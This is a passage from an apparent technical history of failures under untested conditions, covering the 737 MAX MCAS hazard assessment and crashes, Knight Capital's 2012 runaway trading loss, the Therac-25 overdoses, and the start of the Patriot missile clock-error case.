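Investigators differ on how far Boeing reassessed the more powerful version of MCAS. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) notes that pilots evaluated the change in a motion simulator and that Boeing did not change its hazard ratings. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of any MCAS software after the version with only high-speed values. Both accounts can be true, since pilots may have evaluated the new version without anyone updating the formal analysis. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case and that adding low speeds did not require a revision.

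A few hours after the programme's leaders approved the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. He wrote that it operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The FAA official who approved the request did not know about the redesign, and the House committee could not establish whether the technical pilot did.

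Boeing had a commercial reason to keep MCAS inconspicuous, since it wanted NG pilots to move to the MAX without simulator training. According to notes from a 2013 staff meeting, presenting MCAS as a new function might mean "greater certification and training impact". Boeing replied to the committee that it had repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS and its expansion to low speeds, and that FAA staff had seen the new version in flight tests. The Joint Authorities Technical Review offers a way to reconcile these accounts. It found that the FAA received information about MCAS, but in fragments sent to disconnected groups, so hardly anyone could understand the function as a whole.

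### A simulator test without the sensor fault

Aircraft makers use a hazard assessment to decide how much protection a system needs. They list what could go wrong, rate how severe it would be, and derive safety requirements from the rating. Boeing's ratings were "minor", "major", "hazardous" and "catastrophic". A low rating allows a simpler design, so an error in the rating affects the equipment, procedures and training.

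Boeing's engineers listed unwanted MCAS activation as a hazard and had pilots assess it in an engineering simulator. To simulate this, they made the stabilizer move as fast and for as long as MCAS would have. The pilots saw the trim wheel beside them turning, felt the column get heavier and saw the nose dropping.

A false angle-of-attack reading would also have set off the stick shaker, a device that rattles the control column to warn of a stall. It would have distorted the airspeed and altitude readings on one side of the cockpit, so that they no longer matched the other side, and triggered an alert for each disagreement. None of this happened in the tests because the engineers moved the stabilizer directly instead of giving MCAS a false reading.

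Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to evaluate how pilots responded to the stabilizer movement regardless of its cause. This is sensible for testing the aircraft, since the stabilizer has the same effect on the nose whatever sets it moving, and one test can stand in for many faults. But the cause determines what else competes for the pilots' attention, so the approach is a poor test of how they respond. The simulator let pilots react to the aircraft's motion and feel the result, but it did not reproduce the other effects a failed sensor would have on them.

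The tests differed from airline flying in other ways. Test pilots usually know which malfunction is coming and how to respond, whereas airline pilots on a routine flight don't expect one. When members of the Joint Authorities Technical Review tried Boeing's engineering simulator, they found that its manual trim wheel did not reproduce the forces a pilot would feel in the aircraft. Pilots can trim only with this wheel once they have switched off the electric motor.

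### The assumptions behind a "major" rating

Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement and could counter it with the ordinary controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately trim away any extra force and follow memorised procedures. It made the same assumptions for all its models, and FAA rules and guidance supported them.

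The procedure was for a "runaway stabilizer", a fault in which the trim motor keeps moving the stabilizer when it should not. Pilots hold the column firmly and disengage the autopilot and automatic throttle if they are on. They then flip two cutout switches, which disconnect the electric trim, and turn the trim wheel by hand. Because the cutout switches also stop MCAS, Boeing did not think pilots needed to know what was moving the stabilizer.

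Boeing expected pilots to respond to an MCAS malfunction within four seconds. FAA guidance for test flights often allows one second to recognise a malfunction and three more to react, and manufacturers had adopted the same figures in design. In four seconds, MCAS would move the stabilizer by about 1.1 degrees, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support these response times. The three-second figure dated back to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A NASA study had since found that airline pilots took substantially longer to respond to abnormal events, even expected ones.

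On these assumptions, Boeing rated unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major". A major event should be rare and might reduce the pilots' control, remove some backup protection or add to their workload. The rating did not require Boeing to give MCAS a second sensor.

For more extreme manoeuvres, Boeing rated the same failure "hazardous", with a permitted probability of one in 10 million. It met this limit partly by counting how rarely the aircraft would be in such a manoeuvre. If the probability of being in one is one in 1,000, the system can fail with a probability of one in 10,000 and still meet the limit. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the one-in-1,000 figure came from guidance for choosing flight tests and that using it this way was not standard practice.

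When Boeing analysed combinations of sensor failures, it considered only the worst one, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave false readings. It had already rated this combination catastrophic, so it did not repeat the analysis after adding MCAS. As a result, it never analysed the milder and more likely case of a single false reading, which MCAS had made much more dangerous.

Boeing also concluded that several unwanted activations were no worse than one. This is true if the crew completely restores the trim each time, as Boeing had assumed they would, because every activation then begins from the same position.

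### What the crews did

The Lion Air aircraft first had trouble with MCAS in October 2018, on the flight before the crash. The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right, and the captain's stick shaker started during take-off and continued until landing. Once the flaps were retracted, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The crew countered several such movements with electric trim before noticing that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain flipped the cutout switches, then turned the electric trim back on, and the problem returned almost immediately. He switched the electric trim off again, and the crew flew the rest of the way using manual trim.

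The next crew, on Lion Air flight 610, had the same 20-degree difference and the same kinds of warnings. They also countered the first movements with electric trim, then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS inactive. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. They countered each movement but did not fully reverse the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

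In March 2019, the reading from the left angle-of-attack sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after lift-off, 59 degrees above the right one. The captain only partly reversed the first MCAS movement, so the aircraft was still out of trim after he fully reversed the second. The pilots then discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. This stopped MCAS, but the pilots still had to pull on the column to stay level.

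About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, so the crew had probably switched the electric trim back on. Five seconds later MCAS acted again, the nose dropped, and all 157 people on board died. The recorded data do not show why the crew would have restored electric trim. They may have done so because they could not turn the manual trim wheel, which gets harder to move as the aircraft flies faster and further out of trim.

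The differences between the flights make it hard to attribute the outcomes to the pilots' skill alone. The crew that landed safely used the cutout switches, but not immediately, and the captain briefly undid this correct action. The Ethiopian crew also used them, but before restoring the trim. The Joint Authorities Technical Review later recommended that the procedure put more emphasis on using the electric trim switches to get the aircraft back in trim before using the cutout switches.

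MCAS also behaved differently from a runaway stabilizer, the fault pilots had learned to recognise. A runaway stabilizer keeps moving, but MCAS stopped after nine or ten seconds, or as soon as a pilot used the electric trim. The pilots' natural response seemed to work until MCAS started again five seconds later. On Lion Air 610, extending the flaps also seemed to work, and the manual did not explain why.

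The warnings and the movements occurred together, so it is impossible to tell from the flights which confused the pilots more. The NTSB compared the crews' situation with that of Air France flight 447, an Airbus that crashed in 2009 after its pilots received a series of failure messages that did not help them identify the fault. The NTSB recommended that Boeing and other manufacturers assess the effect of every alert that might accompany a failure, and that the FAA develop proper methods of testing assumptions about pilots.

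### The pilot who took more than ten seconds

Boeing already had some evidence that pilots might not react in time. In an email of 1 November 2012, an engineer described how two of the company's test pilots had handled a runaway stabilizer during a steep turn in the simulator. One recognised the failure and dealt with it in about four seconds, with help from the other pilot. The second took more than 10 seconds to use the cutout switches and found the failure "catastrophic", because the aircraft had picked up too much speed to recover.

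The engineer asked colleagues whether training would make pilots react quickly enough to justify a "hazardous" rating, or whether the rating should be "catastrophic" because some pilots would react slowly. Boeing kept the "hazardous" rating. It mentioned the slow reaction in six versions of an internal document between 2015 and 2018 but could find no record of giving any of them to the FAA.

Michael Teal, the MAX's former chief project engineer, told the House committee he had always known that a runaway stabilizer would be catastrophic if the pilots did not intervene. The FAA's administrator, Stephen Dickson, similarly said that responding to one was a well-known procedure for which pilots train. The committee thought these replies did not address the problem, because Boeing had seen one of its own pilots fail to intervene in time.

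One slow reaction in an unusual turn is little evidence of how many airline pilots would be slow. The test also differed from the accident flights, since the pilot let the stabilizer keep moving during a demanding manoeuvre and the simulator gave none of the false warnings. But the result was enough to cast doubt on the assumed four-second reaction time, which no studies supported, especially as the slow pilot was a professional test pilot. Boeing could have learned more by repeating the exercise with airline pilots and a simulated sensor fault.

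In December 2015, an engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in June 2016, in which MCAS kept countering the pilot's trim, another engineer asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty. A colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. Someone else recognised that the aircraft could end up badly out of trim if the pilot fought MCAS, but did not consider this a safety problem. Participants in a meeting that month concluded that a false reading did not require a redesign, because other systems, such as the stick shaker, would also react to it and MCAS was "small in comparison".

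These questions stand out in hindsight because committee staff picked the emails from an estimated 600,000 pages of records after the crashes. The meeting is more revealing than the individual emails because the participants knew that a false reading would set off the stick shaker along with MCAS, and they treated this as a reason not to worry about MCAS.

### Reused assumptions and the certification of changed products

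Like Ariane 5's guidance software, parts of the safety case for MCAS came from earlier designs. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had based MCAS on data, architecture and assumptions from a previous aircraft configuration, without examining closely enough whether they suited the MAX. For example, Boeing had reused parts of the 737 NG's safety analysis and carried over its assumptions about how crews respond to a false angle-of-attack reading.

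Those assumptions may have been reasonable for the NG, where a false reading caused misleading warnings and displays. On the MAX, the same reading also made MCAS push the nose down. Boeing also expected MAX pilots to be experienced NG pilots, but some airlines bought the MAX as their first 737, and the first officer of the Ethiopian flight had gone straight to the MAX.

Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as new, partly because an earlier version was used on the KC-46, a US Air Force refuelling tanker based on the Boeing 767. The tanker's version used two sensors, had less power to push the nose down and moved the stabilizer only once per activation. Its pilots could stop it by pulling back on the column. The tanker's record was therefore weak evidence about the 737 MAX version, which lacked those safeguards.

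The certification process made such gaps easy to miss. Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer that modifies an approved aircraft must show that the changed parts, and any parts affected by the change, meet the applicable standards. It does not have to reassess the rest. The MAX had the same angle-of-attack sensors as the NG, and MCAS did not alter how they worked, so the sensors counted as unaffected.

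The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that certification cover unchanged parts that affect a changed system, as well as the changes themselves. An existing sensor would then be reassessed once its readings could cause MCAS to move the stabilizer. The review also recommended that manufacturers run tests in which pilots do not behave as the designers expect.

Stricter compliance with the existing rules might not have helped much. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2021) found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, yet the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The FAA agreed with all 14 of the office's recommendations, but the one to update the Changed Product Rule was still open in June 2026.

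### The FAA's risk estimate after the first crash

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that explained how to recognise the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading. It instructed crews to set the cutout switches to the cutout position and leave them there, but it did not mention MCAS. The MAX continued to fly while Boeing began working on new software.

In December 2018, the FAA estimated that if Boeing never corrected MCAS, the fleet would have more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during its lifetime, even with the directive in force. The estimate assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, 30 years of service, and one pilot in 100 failing to respond correctly. The House committee accused the FAA of gambling with the public's safety by letting the MAX keep flying after this estimate.

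The risk over the next few months would have looked much smaller than the lifetime total. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years is about one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019, and the roughly 300 MAXs in service would accumulate about 200 aircraft-years over the eight months until then. The chance of another crash in that period was therefore around one in 50. That is still very high for an airliner, but it is easier to see how officials could have regarded the risk as temporary.

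The calculation depended heavily on the share of crews who would fail. At the time, two crews were known to have faced the fault on airline flights, and one had lost the aircraft. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, and later crews had the directive to guide them. But if half of all crews failed instead of one in 100, the same calculation would give about one expected crash in those eight months. The Ethiopian aircraft crashed a little over three months after the FAA prepared its estimate.

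Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee that the agency relied on pilots because they "are part of the system". The risk estimate also relied on them, but its figure for their performance was another assumption about how they would respond to a fault that one crew had already been unable to overcome.

### How much to blame maintenance, crews and airlines

Indonesia's final report on Lion Air 610, published in October 2019, lists nine contributing factors without naming one as the main cause. Five concern the aircraft's design, certification and documentation, including the assumptions about pilots, the reliance on a single sensor, the missing information about MCAS, and a software error that had disabled an alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors.

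The other four concern maintenance and the crews. A repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement sensor, and investigators could not confirm that Lion Air's engineers had tested it properly after installing it. The crew of the previous flight had not recorded the continuous stick shaker or their use of the runaway stabilizer procedure, so neither the mechanics nor the next pilots knew about them. The pilots of flight 610 managed their workload poorly and communicated badly, repeating weaknesses documented in their training records.

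In a simulator, the Indonesian investigators found that the control column became "too heavy" to move after only two MCAS activations without counter-trim. They also thought that pilots who had never heard of MCAS might mistake it for the speed trim system, an older function that also moves the stabilizer automatically but more slowly.

Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, focused almost entirely on MCAS. The NTSB, which took part in the investigation because the aircraft was designed and built in the United States, agreed that unwanted MCAS movements were part of the probable cause, but wanted the report to include the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and failure to manage engine thrust. It also thought Ethiopian Airlines had not prepared its pilots to follow the guidance issued after the Lion Air crash.

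Ethiopian investigators and the NTSB also disagreed about why the sensor failed. The Ethiopians blamed an electrical fault dating from the aircraft's manufacture, while the NTSB thought something had struck the sensor, most likely a bird. If the NTSB was right, this was an ordinary hazard that any MAX could have encountered.

National interests may have influenced both sides, since Ethiopia was investigating its state-owned airline and the United States was defending an aircraft it had certified. The NTSB had a strong case that the report should have examined the crew's actions more closely. The thrust was still high, so the aircraft kept accelerating, which made manual trimming harder. But this does not justify Boeing's assumptions, because the hazard assessment was supposed to account for the pilots airlines actually employ. The NTSB itself had stressed in its 2019 report that designers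 should limit the consequences of human error.

### The redesign and the later certifications

The United States grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, and the FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and disables itself for the rest of the flight if they disagree substantially. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and pilots can now counter its nose-down push with the column alone. The first two changes bring it closer to the tanker's version.

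The FAA also required simulator training that includes an MCAS activation, and regulators from several countries had airline pilots of varied experience test the proposed procedures. The redesign relies less on pilots to correct for a false sensor reading, but one faulty sensor can still set off the stick shaker and the airspeed and altitude alerts.

Regulators in Europe wanted a third source of angle-of-attack data, and Boeing developed an enhanced system that estimates the angle from other measurements. The computers can compare this estimate with the readings from the aircraft's two sensors to work out which sensor is wrong. In December 2022, the US Congress made the system a condition of exempting the MAX 7 and MAX 10 from a deadline for more modern crew alerting. The law also requires a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings.

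The FAA certified the MAX 7 and MAX 10 in 2026. The 2022 law requires both improvements on newly built MAXs starting one year after the MAX 10's certification, and requires airlines to retrofit older ones within three years of it. These deadlines fall in 2027 and 2029. Until the 2029 deadline, airlines can keep flying older MAXs with only the 2020 changes.

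## Knight Capital: the regulator's account of a 45-minute trading loss

Knight Capital's loss began on the one server that did not receive the company's new trading software. That server still had a function that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier.

Knight, based in Jersey City, accounted for about 10 percent of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's October 2013 order penalising the firm gives a detailed account of what went wrong.

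### A function that lost its stopping rule

Knight used an automated router called SMARS to send orders to the market. SMARS received a "parent" order from elsewhere in Knight's system, for instance to buy 1,000 shares for a customer. It then sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges and other trading venues. The software had to count the shares already bought or sold so that it would stop once the parent order was filled.

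An old function in SMARS, Power Peg, had a counting routine for this purpose. Power Peg ran when an order arrived with a particular yes-or-no flag set to "yes". Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers, where a flagged order could still start it. In 2005, Knight moved the counting routine to an earlier point in SMARS's sequence of steps to use it in another application, which disabled Power Peg's stopping rule. Nobody retested Power Peg after the move, and the defect did no harm for seven years because no orders used the function.

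The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) planned to open a programme for small investors' orders on 1 August 2012, but the SEC approved it only on 3 July. Knight wrote new SMARS code so its customers could take part. The new code replaced Power Peg and reused its flag. A flagged order would go to the new programme on an updated server but would start Power Peg on a server with the old code.

According to the SEC, Knight knowingly reused the flag and intended to delete Power Peg at the same time. That plan was safe only if the deletion reached every server before the first flagged order did. *Software Development with Feature Toggles* (2019), a study of how programmers use such flags, instead describes the reuse as inadvertent.

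### One order through both versions

Suppose a customer wants to buy 1,000 shares at $20 each, and SMARS splits the order into child orders of 100 shares. If the count works, the software adds 100 to it after each purchase. The count reaches 1,000 after ten purchases and the software stops, having spent $20,000.

On the eighth server, Power Peg sends the same ten child orders, but its count never rises, so it keeps sending more until someone stops it. The customer wanted only 1,000 shares, so Knight owns the rest. Another part of Knight's system detects that the parent order is complete but doesn't pass this to SMARS.

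On 1 August, each parent order that reached Power Peg led to an average of about 19,000 trades totaling 1.87 million shares. At that rate over 45 minutes, the invented order would have been filled in about a second and a half. By the end of the 45 minutes, Knight would have spent about $37 million on it. If the customer had wanted to sell, Knight would have sold shares it did not own and would have had to buy them later at the market price.

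### The morning of 1 August

Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, on a few servers at a time. One of its technicians missed the eighth server. Knight did not require a second technician to check, and it had no written procedures for installing code on SMARS, although other groups in the firm had them.

The first orders for the new programme arrived before the market opened on 1 August. Between about 8:01 a.m. and the opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

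The SEC considered the emails an opportunity to fix the problem in time. It is hard to judge how good an opportunity they were, because the order does not give the number of similar emails staff received on an ordinary day. It also does not explain why the early orders produced error messages rather than runaway trading.

After the market opened, the seven updated servers handled orders correctly, while the eighth sent child orders without stopping. Senior staff soon noticed large positions building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to customers' orders. That account also held positions from other sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. The technology team looked for the fault while SMARS continued to trade.

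During the search, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This put Power Peg back into use on all of them, because customers' orders were still arriving with the flag set. More parent orders then ran without a stopping rule.

Knight's rollback did not restore the conditions under which SMARS had worked the day before, because orders were still arriving with the flag set. Returning to the previous version is usually a sensible response to trouble after an update, but Knight would also have had to clear the flag or hold back the orders that carried it. Disconnecting SMARS from the market would have worked even if nobody knew the cause. The SEC's order does not include the time of the rollback, so the rollback's share of the loss is unknown.

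### Positions, prices and the size of the loss

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million completed trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

Trading on this scale moved prices. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Knight said the erroneous orders had not hurt its clients, but the SEC found that they had caused some other market participants to trade at worse prices and others at better ones. The NYSE's owner reviewed trading in 148 stocks and cancelled trades in only six, according to The Trade, so Knight had to close most of its positions in the market.

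Accounts of the failure put the loss at either $440 million or $460 million. Knight gave the lower figure in a statement the next day, reported in The Global Treasurer's *Knight Capital Suffers US$440m Trading Loss from Software Glitch* (2012). In its third-quarter results, Knight reported a pre-tax loss of $461.1 million, including related costs. That loss was about 7 percent of the combined value of the unwanted positions.

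A group of investors rescued Knight with $400 million on 6 August. The 2019 study of feature toggles wrongly reports that the company went bankrupt. Gandel (2012), in *Trading plummets at Knight Capital*, reported that volume on Knight Match, one of Knight's trading systems, fell 44 percent in August. In July 2013 Knight's parent company merged with another trading firm, GETCO, to form KCG Holdings.

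### An untested function in an untested configuration

All eight of Knight's servers ran the code installed on them, and no machine had broken down. But Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, told Bloomberg TV that "Technology breaks", according to InvestmentNews' *On the ropes, Knight Capital seeks buyers*.

The failure occurred under untested conditions. Knight did not test Power Peg after altering it and, as far as the SEC's account shows, never tested what would happen if a flagged order reached a server that still had the old code.

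It took both mistakes to cause a loss of this size. If Power Peg's count had still worked, the eighth server would have sent some orders to the wrong places but stopped when each was complete. The old code would probably not have started Power Peg at all if Knight had given the new programme its own flag.

A component test in 2005 could have found the missing stopping rule by sending Power Peg one order and checking whether it stopped. Finding the missed server required checking the eight machines Knight was actually using, because a laboratory test of the new code would presumably have used the right version.

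### What the staged installation could have shown

In a filing quoted by Mondo Visione, Knight said the software was installed "that day", but the SEC dates the first installations to Friday 27 July. Knight therefore had at most three trading days with the new code on some servers before the programme opened.

Installing software in stages is a good precaution if the first machines meet the conditions that might cause trouble. In those three days, the updated servers could show whether the new code interfered with ordinary orders. They could not show how SMARS would treat real orders for a programme that had not begun. The missed server gave no sign of trouble either, because it handled ordinary orders as it always had. (AI services have also had faults confined to some of their servers.)

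Installing the code in stages may even have made the mistake harder to notice. On 30 July, a server with the old code was normal because Knight had not finished the installation. It became a fault only once the last stage was supposed to be complete. Someone needed to check at that point, and comparing the installed software on all eight servers would have revealed the mistake. Knight could also have sent a flagged test order to each server while it was disconnected from the market.

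Knight could also have introduced the flagged orders gradually, starting with one order on one server and watching the result before moving to the next. The eighth server would still have failed when it received its first flagged order. But at the average rate on 1 August, one runaway order stopped after a minute would have traded about 42,000 shares, compared with the 397 million that Knight traded.

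The SEC thought a written procedure for double-checking the installation could have prevented the failure. That is plausible, though a second technician working from the same incomplete list of servers might have missed the same server. An automatic comparison of all the servers handling live orders would not depend on that list.

### Dormant code in other companies

Programmers often use flags like Knight's to install a feature before switching it on, or to switch it off quickly if it causes trouble. They are supposed to remove most flags once the feature is permanent, but often leave them in place.

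*Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems* (Tërnava, 2026) tracked the flags in two large programs over several years. Kubernetes developers, whose program runs software across groups of computers, added 603 flags and removed 448. GitLab developers, whose program is a platform for building software, added 3,442 and removed 3,038. Some of these additions and removals only reorganised the code. The median flag lasted 734 days in Kubernetes and 185 in GitLab, so a flag's age alone does not show whether someone has forgotten it.

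*Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chandratre and Datar, 2026) cites the Knight case as a reason to remove stale feature flags. The delivery company DoorDash had more than 56,000 flags in May 2026 and classed 1,659 of them as stale. Chandratre and Datar built a system of AI agents that deletes a stale flag and the code that is no longer needed, at an average cost of $4.79. An engineer first confirms which setting to make permanent. The agents produced usable changes for 45 of 50 flags, though 14 of those changes needed minor revisions. For the other five, the agents missed one or two links in a long chain of code, and an engineer had to complete the removal.

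Tools like this deal with code that nobody has deleted yet. Knight had deleted the Power Peg function from the new version of its software, but the eighth server never received that version. Deleting the function in 2003 would have been much safer, because Knight would then have had nine years of updates in which to replace any copy it had missed. The risk came from deleting the old function and giving its flag a new meaning in the same update.

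### The missing limits

Most of these precautions depend on somebody thinking about old code or checking the installation, but Knight could also have limited the damage without knowing that Power Peg existed.

Knight had no adequate check comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Such a check needs only the rule that a router should not buy more shares than the customer ordered. Knight did have a control that stopped orders priced too far from the current market price, but it did not cover the 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened. Even where the control applied, it could not stop large numbers of orders at ordinary prices.

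Knight also had no automatic halt linked to the firm's capital. The account that collected the unmatched trades had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop any orders. If the positions had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed the limit in less than a second. Staff had to watch a screen that showed positions but not limits, sent no alerts, and updated late when trading was heavy.

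An automatic halt has a cost too. If the limit is too low, a busy but normal day can trigger it and leave customers' orders unfilled. Knight had plenty of room to avoid this, however. Suppose it had set a limit of $100 million, 50 times higher than the one it ignored. At a steady rate, trading would have stopped after about 40 seconds, and a 7 percent loss on those positions would have been $7 million. Knight already used automatic shutdowns for some strategies of one trading group, so the idea was familiar to the firm. (Developers of AI agents have to decide where to put similar limits.)

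Finally, Knight had no procedure for serious incidents. The technology team had to diagnose an unfamiliar fault in a live market without clear guidance on when to disconnect the router. With such a procedure, they could have stopped the trading first and looked for the cause afterwards.

An earlier incident had given Knight reason to look for these gaps. In October 2011, after a weekend disaster-recovery test, one of its trading desks went on using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved to stop quoting prices after a trade, and added a test-data check to a checklist. It did not ask whether other systems could send erroneous orders for other reasons. The SEC criticised this narrow response. That criticism relies little on hindsight, because Knight could have set a general limit on erroneous orders without predicting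 which system would fail next.

### The penalty and the rules that followed

The SEC fined Knight $12 million, less than 3 percent of what the failure cost it, and required it to pay for an independent review of its software development and risk controls. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* describes the case as the first enforcement action under the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010.

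The rule already required brokers to have controls that would prevent duplicate orders and orders exceeding preset capital limits. Knight's compliance staff reviewed the firm's controls in 2011 and concluded that it complied. They mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended, a method that could not reveal missing controls, and they did not consider what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned.

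In 2014 the SEC adopted *Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity*, which requires exchanges, clearing agencies and large alternative trading venues to maintain reliable systems, review them every year and report disruptions. Knight's failure was among the incidents that prompted the regulation, according to a legal commentary published by Mondaq, but the SEC did not extend it to brokers generally. KCG, the company formed by Knight's merger, was among those that had asked for a narrower scope.

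Brokers instead received guidance in March 2015, when FINRA, the industry body that oversees them in the US, recommended practices for firms that trade by algorithm, including how to develop and test software. A rule approved in 2016 requires people who design or significantly modify trading algorithms to register with FINRA.

In April 2023 the SEC proposed extending its 2014 regulation to more firms, including some large brokers. SIFMA, a trade association for brokers and banks, objected that existing obligations and market forces had already made its members' systems resilient. Knight's case only partly supports this argument, because an existing rule covered the failure but Knight still lacked the required controls after the rule had been in force for a year. Better enforcement might have helped as much as a new rule, though one firm's record in 2012 is weak evidence about the industry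 a decade later.

The SEC withdrew the proposal on 12 June 2025 along with 13 others. It noted that it would have to restart the rulemaking process to take any new action, according to Mikkelson and Occhipinto's *SEC Withdraws Proposed Rules Affecting Investment Advisors, Funds and Broker-Dealers* (2025). In June 2026 the SEC also proposed amending the market access rule, but Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026) describes these as conforming amendments, which would adjust the rule to the repeal of other trading regulations.

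## Five further failures outside tested conditions

The investigators of Ariane 5, the 737 MAX and Knight Capital had good access to the records. The evidence on five other failures is more uneven. US government auditors examined the Patriot missile failure, and an independent board examined the loss of the Schiaparelli Mars lander. CrowdStrike investigated its own faulty update. No official body investigated the Therac-25 radiation machine, and the NTSB was still investigating the Airbus A320 incident in May 2026.

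### Therac-25: reused software without the old interlocks

The Therac-25 treated cancer patients with beams of electrons or X-rays. Its maker, the Canadian state-owned company AECL, installed 11 machines in the United States and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987 the machines gave six patients massive overdoses, and some died of their injuries. The standard account, Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), is based on publicly available documents. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that these give only partial information on how AECL developed the software.

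To make X-rays, the machine fired a very strong electron beam at a metal target. For electron treatment it used a much weaker beam, which magnets spread over the patient. A rotating turntable put the right equipment in the beam's path. The great danger was that the strong beam would fire with no target in the way.

An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that guarded against this. For the Therac-25, AECL reused routines from its older machines but left out some of the hardware protection because it expected the computer to do the same job.

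In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when the patient needed electrons. She changed the letter to "e" and carried on. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss a correction made within that time. The screen showed an electron treatment while the machine delivered the strong beam. A second patient at the same hospital received an overdose in the same way three weeks later. AECL had failed to reproduce the fault, but the hospital's physicist and the operator reproduced it by practising until they could type fast enough.

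The Therac-20's software contained the same error, but there it only blew fuses, because hardware interlocks stopped the beam. The older machine's good record depended on both the software and the interlocks, and AECL had kept only the software.

AECL did most of its testing on the complete machine, but testers who entered settings at an ordinary pace could not have triggered the fault. An AECL manager told users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours but, when questioned, said he meant 2,700 hours of use. The company's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors, partly because testing had supposedly reduced them.

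The last overdose, in Yakima, Washington, came from a different error. The software checked the turntable's position only when a certain variable was not zero. Each pass through a routine added one to this variable, which could hold only values from 0 to 255. On every 256th pass it returned to zero, and the software skipped the check. If the operator pressed a button at that moment, the beam could fire with the turntable in the wrong place.

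A patient at Yakima had already received an overdose in December 1985. AECL had modified the Yakima machine three months earlier in response to an accident in Hamilton, Ontario, according to Leveson and Turner. The company suspected that a faulty switch had caused the Hamilton accident but could not reproduce the failure, so it could not test whether its modification had removed the cause.

The Therac-25 only partly matches the other cases. The fast correction at Tyler was a condition the tests had left out, and the missing interlocks made a new combination of parts. But the Yakima fault, a variable that returned to zero, was a programming mistake, present in every treatment and dangerous only by coincidence. Leveson and Turner considered the accidents unusual for this reason, since most computer-related accidents they knew of came from faulty requirements, such as conditions that nobody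 had provided for. A tester told to correct entries quickly would probably have found the Tyler fault, but reading the code would have been a more likely way to find the Yakima one.

AECL eventually added independent hardware protection, but such backups are not always as independent as they look. In *The Therac-25*, written 30 years after the accidents, Leveson warned that software often controls the hardware backups engineers still use.

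### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery, a group of launchers with a radar and a control computer, was supposed to shoot the missile down but never fired. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, traced the failure to how the computer handled time. According to its report *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the battery had been running continuously for more than 100 hours.

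The army had designed the Patriot as a mobile system against aircraft and cruise missiles. GAO's *Patriot Missile Software Problem* notes that nobody had used it against Scuds before or expected it to run for long periods. Crews were supposed to move it often, and a restart reset the clock to zero.

After detecting a target, the Patriot's radar predicted where the target would be next and searched only that region, called the range gate. The prediction used the target's speed and the time since the last detection. The system's clock stored time as a whole number of tenths of a second, so the computer multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds.

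A computer cannot store 0.1 exactly in binary, just as nobody can write one third exactly as a decimal. In binary, 0.1 is 0.000110011001100… and the pattern never ends. The Patriot's registers held 24 bits, and the computer cut off the rest. The stored number was about 0.0999999046, which is too small by about 0.0000000954. The error therefore grew like this:

- In 100 hours the clock counted 100 × 60 × 60 × 10 = 3,600,000 tenths of a second.
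- Each tenth came out 0.0000000954 seconds short.
- The total error was 3,600,000 × 0.0000000954, or about 0.343 seconds.

GAO put a Scud's speed at roughly Mach 5, or 3,750 miles an hour, which is about 1,676 metres a second. At that speed, the missile would travel about 575 metres in 0.343 seconds. GAO's table gives a shift of 687 metres, which implies a speed of about 2,000 metres a second. On either figure, the radar's search area was off by more than half a kilometre.

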